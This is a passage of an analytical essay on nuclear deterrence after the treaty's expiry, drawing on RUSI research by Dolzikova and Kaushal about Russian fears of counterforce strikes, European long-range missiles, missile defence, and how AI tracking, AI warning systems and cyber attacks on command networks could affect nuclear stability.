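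If that is right, the first stage is unlikely to give anyone a reason to strike first in 2028. The effect on the arms race could come much sooner. New missiles take many years to develop, so planners in Moscow and Beijing have to prepare now for what the United States might have in 2035. Wang and MacKenzie write in their CSIS article that Golden Dome may influence Russian and Chinese forces before its design is settled, and even if the next president cancels it.

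### Why China's growth does not reassure Moscow

Kaushal and Dolzikova found little sign in Russian military writing of relief at China's rise as a third large nuclear power, even though the United States would have to divide its weapons between two opponents. They did find some concern that China gives Washington an excuse to put missiles in the Pacific that could also be used against Russia. Admiral Igor Kostyukov, a senior military intelligence officer, has argued that American missiles in East Asia threaten Russia's strategic missile forces. Nikolai Patrushev, a close adviser to Putin, has criticised Japan's purchase of 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles, though Japan is clearly buying them with China in mind.

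The underlying problem is that the United States sizes its forces against Russia and China combined, while each of them considers only the threat to itself. If the United States deployed 500 more warheads to deter China, Moscow would see 500 more that could be aimed at Russia. Any American force large enough to deter both countries will look excessive to each of them. Dolzikova and Kaushal conclude that limits that were already fragile between two powers become "untenable" among three.

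The 2025 paper acknowledges that there is little evidence of what Russians think about this. It identifies only one article that discussed how a third power might gain from a nuclear war between the other two, and which suggested that American conventional missiles would offset the risk for Washington. Moscow has supported China's fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium, and cooperated with Beijing on nuclear command and control. It evidently prefers a strong Chinese arsenal, even if it doubts this will shift the balance in Russia's favour.

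### What Dolzikova recommends for Europe

Dolzikova's own paper for RUSI came out on 29 January 2026, a week before the treaty expired. It draws partly on a roundtable that RUSI held in Brussels in October 2025, where officials from NATO countries and outside experts spoke without attribution. She also used government documents, other research and further discussions. She says the paper is not definitive, because the subject is broad and the research was limited in scope and time.

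According to the paper, NATO has much stronger conventional forces than Russia overall, but Russia has more ground troops, long-range missiles and cheap drones than Europe. NATO's superior air power makes up for this, but its aircraft first have to get past Russian air defences, and for that they depend heavily on American systems. If the Americans left, Europe would lose part of the advantage in the air that offsets its weakness on land.

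Her first recommendation in the RUSI paper is therefore to keep the United States committed to Europe. She also wants European countries, especially those without nuclear weapons, to invest in deep precision strike and in air and missile defence. The aim is to convince Moscow that it could not control what happened after a limited incursion into NATO territory or a limited nuclear strike.

She is more tentative about nuclear forces. She says Britain and France should reassess their postures and Britain should consider reintroducing a substrategic weapon, but she presents more flexible nuclear forces as a long-term option. The Council on Geostrategy's *Rebuilding the ladder* goes further and argues that Britain is missing a rung on the escalation ladder, which neither its submarine-launched Trident missiles nor conventional missiles can fill. RUSI's *British–German Nuclear Cooperation* also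 says the main weakness in Europe's deterrent is a lack of flexibility, but it treats joint work on conventional missiles as part of the answer.

In Bloomberg's *Europe Talks Nuclear Weapons After US Delivers Reality Check*, Dolzikova said of a shared European arsenal, "I don't think that's feasible." The reporter paraphrases her as saying that Europe's best move for now is to build advanced non-nuclear weapons that can threaten valuable targets inside Russia.

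She also wants NATO countries to plan their conventional and nuclear operations together. Britain and France agreed in 2025 to set up a Nuclear Steering Group. According to IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025), the group will give political direction to cooperation between their separate forces. Dolzikova would use it to expand that cooperation. Finally, she recommends managing the risks of all this through clearer signals, measures to prevent misunderstanding, and arms control where possible.

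### Whether British and French warheads would get through

Britain and France have about 400 deployed warheads between them, far fewer to spare than Russia if defences improve. In research published in February 2026, Kaushal warned that Russia might be able to intercept their missiles within ten years. He said in Politico's *Russia could intercept European nukes ‘within ten years,’ experts warn* (2026) that the ability to strike Moscow "underpins the credibility of Europe's independent nuclear deterrents".

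Particle.news' *RUSI Warns Russia's Evolving Defenses Could Undermine UK and French Nuclear Deterrents* describes Moscow's several layers of defence, including the A-235 and S-500 systems. American and Israeli defences reportedly stopped close to 90 per cent of large Iranian missile attacks in 2024, and similar performance around Moscow could weaken a small European strike.

The comparison with Iran is open to objection because warheads from long-range submarine missiles arrive faster than most of Iran's missiles and may come with decoys. Russia would also need enough interceptors to keep up a high success rate, and it could not defend all its cities as heavily as Moscow.

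A British attack might still do damage even if defences intercepted 90 per cent of the warheads. If a submarine fired 40 warheads at Moscow and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, four would arrive on average, and there would be a 98.5 per cent chance of at least one arriving. That might satisfy a government that relies on minimum deterrence, but it would be much less reassuring to one that wants assured retaliation. If the defences instead failed or succeeded as a whole, there would be a real chance that no warheads arrived, even with the same average.

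Kaushal's warning describes a situation for Britain and France that Russian officers would recognise as similar to their own. According to the same summary, the warning led to calls for hypersonic and long-range strike weapons, which those officers also fear.

### Safer before a war, more dangerous within one

In the February RUSI commentary, Dolzikova and Kaushal warn that even small purchases of conventional missiles by American allies can make Russia feel more vulnerable, because Moscow counts them as part of a combined threat. Yet the January paper recommends such missiles. The 2025 paper explains why someone might accept both the warning and the recommendation.

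The stability–instability paradox usually means that if neither side can win a nuclear war, both may feel freer to fight a conventional one. Kaushal and Dolzikova use the term for a trade-off between peacetime and wartime. Before a war, a Russian leader who doubts his second-strike capability takes a greater risk by threatening limited nuclear use or starting an invasion that depends on such threats. But once a war has started, the same doubt pushes him to use nuclear weapons early and in large numbers.

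Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on two probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of war over some period and a 10 per cent chance that a war would lead to large-scale nuclear use, so the overall risk of such use is 1 per cent. If new European missiles cut the chance of war to 6 per cent but double the chance that a war would escalate this far, the overall risk rises to 1.2 per cent. The missiles would have to halve the chance of war to keep the overall risk at 1 per cent.

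The 2025 paper gives no such estimate. It calls such investments "(arguably) justifiable" and suggests that NATO could exploit Russia's fear of counterforce to reduce the scope for limited nuclear use. The argument is strongest if Moscow is tempted to attack but can be deterred. It is much weaker if a war begins by accident, because the missiles would then bring the danger without having prevented the war.

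Some of Dolzikova's recommendations are riskier than others. Interceptors around a European airbase may lead Russia to fire more weapons at the base, but they cannot hit a Russian radar or command post. Deep-strike missiles can hit parts of Russia's nuclear force. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has struck an early-warning radar at Armavir and damaged three strategic bombers on the ground.

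Kaushal and Dolzikova also consider a clash between Russia and Turkey that starts in the Middle East. Turkey's allies might not be obliged to join. But if Turkish missiles had damaged Russia's warning system and a nuclear-armed ally intervened later, Russia would already be weakened when it faced that ally. Moscow therefore has a reason to treat an attack by one country as the start of a wider war.

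Europe could also give up limited nuclear options, on the grounds that nobody can be sure of keeping a nuclear war limited. It would then rely on conventional forces to stop an invasion, and on long-range conventional strikes if it needed to escalate. This would spare Britain the cost of a new substrategic weapon. But it would not remove Russia's fear of counterforce, and could increase it if Europe bought more missiles to compensate. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, supports European long-range strike weapons but notes that such weapons are central to Russian ideas about managing escalation.

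The choice of targets might therefore matter more than the choice between nuclear and conventional weapons. Strikes on bridges, fuel depots and troops would help to stop an invasion without weakening Russia's ability to retaliate. But European commanders under attack would also have good reason to destroy Russia's bombers, because the aircraft that carry its nuclear cruise missiles also fire conventional ones.

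Arms control could ease some of this pressure, and the 2025 paper suggests that NATO could later link its new weapons to mutual reductions. But by February 2026 Dolzikova and Kaushal called the prospects for arms control "dim". Russia wants British and French weapons included, but Britain and France regard their arsenals as already close to the minimum. Until that changes, Europe would be taking on the wartime risk with little prospect of reducing it through negotiation.

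## Artificial intelligence, sensors and cyber operations

Dolzikova does not appear to have published anything about artificial intelligence or discussed it in the press, though she may have mentioned it at an event. The closest publications on her RUSI profile are *Silicon Lifeline*, about Western electronics in Russian weapons, and *The Orlan Complex*, about the supply chain of a Russian drone. Her January 2026 paper mentions cyberspace in a list of Russian threats taken from Britain's 2025 defence review.

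The 2025 paper does not discuss AI or cyber operations either, but one passage comes close. Kaushal and Dolzikova report that, in unofficial talks, military officials from Russian allies such as China listed signs that the United States was getting better at targeting Russian nuclear forces. They named more accurate submarine missiles, conventional precision strike, and the spread of surveillance and processing power. The evidence is thin because it comes from a May 2025 interview with a former senior American defence official, who was recounting what foreign officers said about Russia's problem, and because processing power need not mean AI.

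In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) assess AI in nuclear command and control separately from its effect on second strikes and its use in non-nuclear weapons. The separation is useful because AI could make nuclear war more likely without playing any part in a launch order.

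### Finding launchers and submarines

To destroy a mobile missile launcher, an attacker has to spot it, tell it apart from other vehicles, track it and get a weapon there before it drives away. The attacker must do this for nearly every launcher at about the same time, since the first explosions will warn the other crews.

AI can help a lot with telling vehicles apart. Satellites collect more images than people can study, but software can search them for anything shaped like a launcher. It can then check the matches against radar images or intercepted radio signals, a technique engineers call sensor fusion.

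Suppose 50 launchers share a region with 50,000 ordinary lorries. One sensor correctly identifies 90 per cent of the launchers but also misidentifies 1 per cent of the lorries as launchers. A second sensor of a different kind has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first's. The attacker counts only vehicles that both sensors identify as launchers. The defender then deploys 200 decoys, and each sensor misidentifies a decoy as a launcher 90 per cent of the time.

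| Invented case | Launchers found | Lorries mistaken for launchers | Decoys mistaken for launchers | Share of targets that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 45 | 500 | – | 8% |
| Two sensors | 41 | 5 | – | 89% |
| Two sensors, with decoys | 41 | 5 | 162 | 20% |

Combining data from both sensors turns an almost useless target list into a good one, but decoys largely undo the improvement. With decoys, the attacker would have to hit 208 objects to destroy 41 launchers. Requiring both sensors to agree also raises the number of missed launchers from five to nine. If each of the nine carried three warheads, 27 warheads would be left.

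Launchers can also move. After half an hour at 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be up to 20 kilometres from where the satellite saw it. If it could drive in any direction, the attacker would have about 1,260 square kilometres to search. If analysing the image took ten of those 30 minutes and AI cut that to one, the area would shrink by half, to about 620 square kilometres. Most of the remaining time is the missile's flight, which faster analysis does not shorten. The attacker would have to keep watching the launcher and send corrections to the missile in flight.

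Russian officers have some reason to take American sensors seriously. According to a Russian article cited by Kaushal and Dolzikova, until recently even American satellites could link surveillance to rapid strikes only in a small theatre, such as Iraq in 2003. Russian writers have since noted how quickly American satellites supply Ukraine with data. Moscow expected its Murmansk-BN jamming system to disrupt its opponents' systems, but it has failed to do so.

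Kaushal and Dolzikova write in their 2025 paper that Russia must be confident that better NATO surveillance will not cancel out the benefit of mobile launchers. They also note that each additional launcher gives the other side more to find and hit. AI-aided tracking fits this argument well, because anything that makes mobile launchers easier to find weakens Russia's second-strike capability.

Submarines are harder to find because light and most radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound. AI can pick out a faint engine noise from the background, but only if a sensor was close enough to record it.

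Finding a submarine once may not be enough to destroy it. Kaushal and Dolzikova estimate that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge could damage a submarine six kilometres away. If a submarine moves away at 10 kilometres an hour and its pursuers take five hours to respond, it could be anywhere within an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. Covering that area would take at least 70 such explosions. Quieter engines, decoys that imitate a submarine's noise, and patrols in waters defended by a friendly navy make submarines even harder to hunt. A breakthrough in detection would be especially serious for Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and may have only one submarine on patrol.

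Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a November 2025 interview that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, but that arms races and short response times will remain dangerous. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), who introduced the scholarly roundtable on emerging technology, are more pessimistic. They write that new technologies are affecting stability in ways that mean assumptions of rationality and deterrence "no longer hold".

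Winter-Levy and Lalwani seem more likely to be right on the narrower question of a disarming strike. The attacker would have to track almost every launcher and submarine, and cannot rehearse that against a real enemy. But an arms race takes much less to start, because a government may build more missiles if it merely suspects that tracking has improved.

HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, found concern in both Western and Chinese writing, perhaps enough to support greater openness between China and European states. It warns that rushing to deploy technologies that seem intended for a disarming strike would speed up an arms race instead of strengthening deterrence. If European countries bought AI to track mobile launchers as well as the long-range missiles Dolzikova recommends, they would find it harder to persuade Moscow that the missiles were meant for bridges and fuel depots.

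AI might also make Russia less dependent on early nuclear use by helping it plan conventional missile attacks. Planning large attacks takes many people; the American air campaign against Iraq in 1991 used 300 strike planners. Kaushal and Dolzikova found no public record of Russia firing more than 82 missiles at Ukraine in a day, and suspect that limited planning capacity is part of the reason. They add that better planning and larger missile stocks could lead Russia to rely more on conventional weapons if European defences do not improve. Planning software would also make Russia's conventional attacks more dangerous.

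### How AI could affect the decision to launch

AI could influence a nuclear decision without controlling any weapons, by sorting warning data, estimating what the enemy is doing, or ranking possible responses. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview, the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss whether such help would reduce the danger or make escalation faster and harder to follow.

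Artificial intelligence could give leaders more or less time to decide. If software interprets a radar signal in one minute instead of four, a leader with seven minutes to respond has three more minutes to think. But commanders may come to expect a quicker answer, and an enemy with the same tools may use up the extra time by acting sooner.

Even a very good warning system can produce unreliable alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. The warning system never misses an attack, but it raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Only about one alarm in 11 would then be real. If AI cut false alarms to one day in 10,000, about half the alarms would be real, so an officer who trusted every alarm would still be wrong about half of them.

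Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. An AI system would have no real nuclear attack to learn from, so its designers would have to train it on exercises and simulations, which might not include unusual patterns of sunlight.

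Officers could check an alarm against a different kind of sensor, software could show how uncertain its estimates are, and training could include cases in which the computer is wrong. These precautions are of little use if leaders believe they must fire within minutes.

Slovic and Lin (2026) similarly argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI could cause a nuclear war, even without a future system that is more capable than humans and beyond their control.

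A government could also automate the launch itself. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argued in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that this could make a nuclear threat more credible, because leaders would have limited their own ability to back down. They also warned of a substantial risk of malfunction.

In Schelling's model, an enemy that gains less from a surprise attack can tolerate a greater risk that the other side will attack by mistake. Automatic retaliation reduces the enemy's gain, but the machine's errors add to that risk. If the gain fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the risk the enemy could tolerate would rise from 20 to 30 per cent. Automation would widen the gap between the tolerable risk and the actual risk only if it added less than ten percentage points to the risk of a mistaken attack. The enemy would also have to know about the system and believe that it worked.

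The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. It is the slow backup procedure that Kaushal and Dolzikova describe. A faster version would address Russia's fear of a strike on its command posts, but they do not suggest that Russia is building one with AI. Their argument about short warning times does not cover how software might affect leaders' judgement. Other researchers argue that it could lead to biased or hurried decisions.

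### Cyber attacks on nuclear command and control

A cyber attack could stop a launch order without damaging any missiles. The attacker would first need a way into networks that governments usually keep separate from the public internet, perhaps through a supplier or a maintenance computer. The planted code would have to stay hidden through software updates and still work when needed. Testing it on the real network could expose it. AI speeds up the search for software flaws, which helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them.

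Nuclear states protect themselves by sending orders through several channels, such as landlines, satellites, aircraft and very-low-frequency radio. If an attack has an independent 80 per cent chance of blocking each channel, it would block all of them 41 per cent of the time with four channels and 26 per cent of the time with six. Extra channels help much less if they all depend on the same faulty software.

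The attacker might not need to block the order for long. Kaushal and Dolzikova's point about missile strikes that delay a Russian launch by a few minutes would apply equally to a cyber attack, though they do not extend it that far.

States may also misread the intent behind a cyber operation. An intruder may only want to read what is on a warning network, but the same access could be used to shut it down. Some networks carry both conventional and nuclear messages. If NATO disrupted such a network to slow Russia's air force, Moscow might think a nuclear attack was coming. The clause in Russia's 2020 nuclear policy about attacks on sites needed for retaliation did not require the attack to be physical.

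A country that discovers an intruder in its network during a crisis cannot be sure that it has found all the planted code. It may raise its alert level or give field commanders more authority in case the network fails later. Keeping nuclear and conventional networks separate would reduce the risk of confusion, but it would cost more, and a separate nuclear network may be easier for an enemy to identify.

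The European Leadership Network lists AI-powered cyber operations and AI for surveillance among ten technologies that could affect crisis stability over the next ten years. In its commentary on the list, the network nevertheless doubts that emerging technology marks a complete break in nuclear deterrence. That seems reasonable for cyber operations, since governments have worried about losing contact with their forces since they first had nuclear weapons. The newer difficulty is that an intruder can prepare an attack in peacetime and leave the victim unsure whether one has begun.

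### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. SIPRI (2025) is more reserved, reporting that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intended to maintain human control.

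Paul Scharre and Michael Depp had called for a commitment of this kind in 2024. Two years later, in War on the Rocks, they described the statement by China and the United States as a valuable first step but overall progress as "modest". In July 2026, after two days of meetings near Rome, a group of Nobel laureates issued a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, *AI for peace*, 2026). The declaration is an appeal and does not bind any government.

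A president could keep the promise in the 2024 statement while relying on software for the warning, the estimate of the enemy's intentions and the list of possible responses. Other countries would also struggle to check compliance, because no nuclear power wants to open its command system to inspectors. SIPRI adds that AI in non-nuclear military systems can affect the conditions in which leaders make nuclear decisions. Because the statement covers launch decisions, it does not restrict AI that searches for mobile launchers or breaks into networks.

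The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) recommends that the European Union raise the subject at international summits on military AI and in discussions under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also recommends that the EU fund research to identify which uses of AI are most dangerous.

HCSS suggests starting with space, where China and European countries share some concerns. It warns that interfering with early-warning satellites or nuclear communications could cause serious miscalculation. An agreement not to interfere with those systems would be more relevant to Russia's fears than a promise about human control, because the attack Russian officers describe begins by blinding their warning system.
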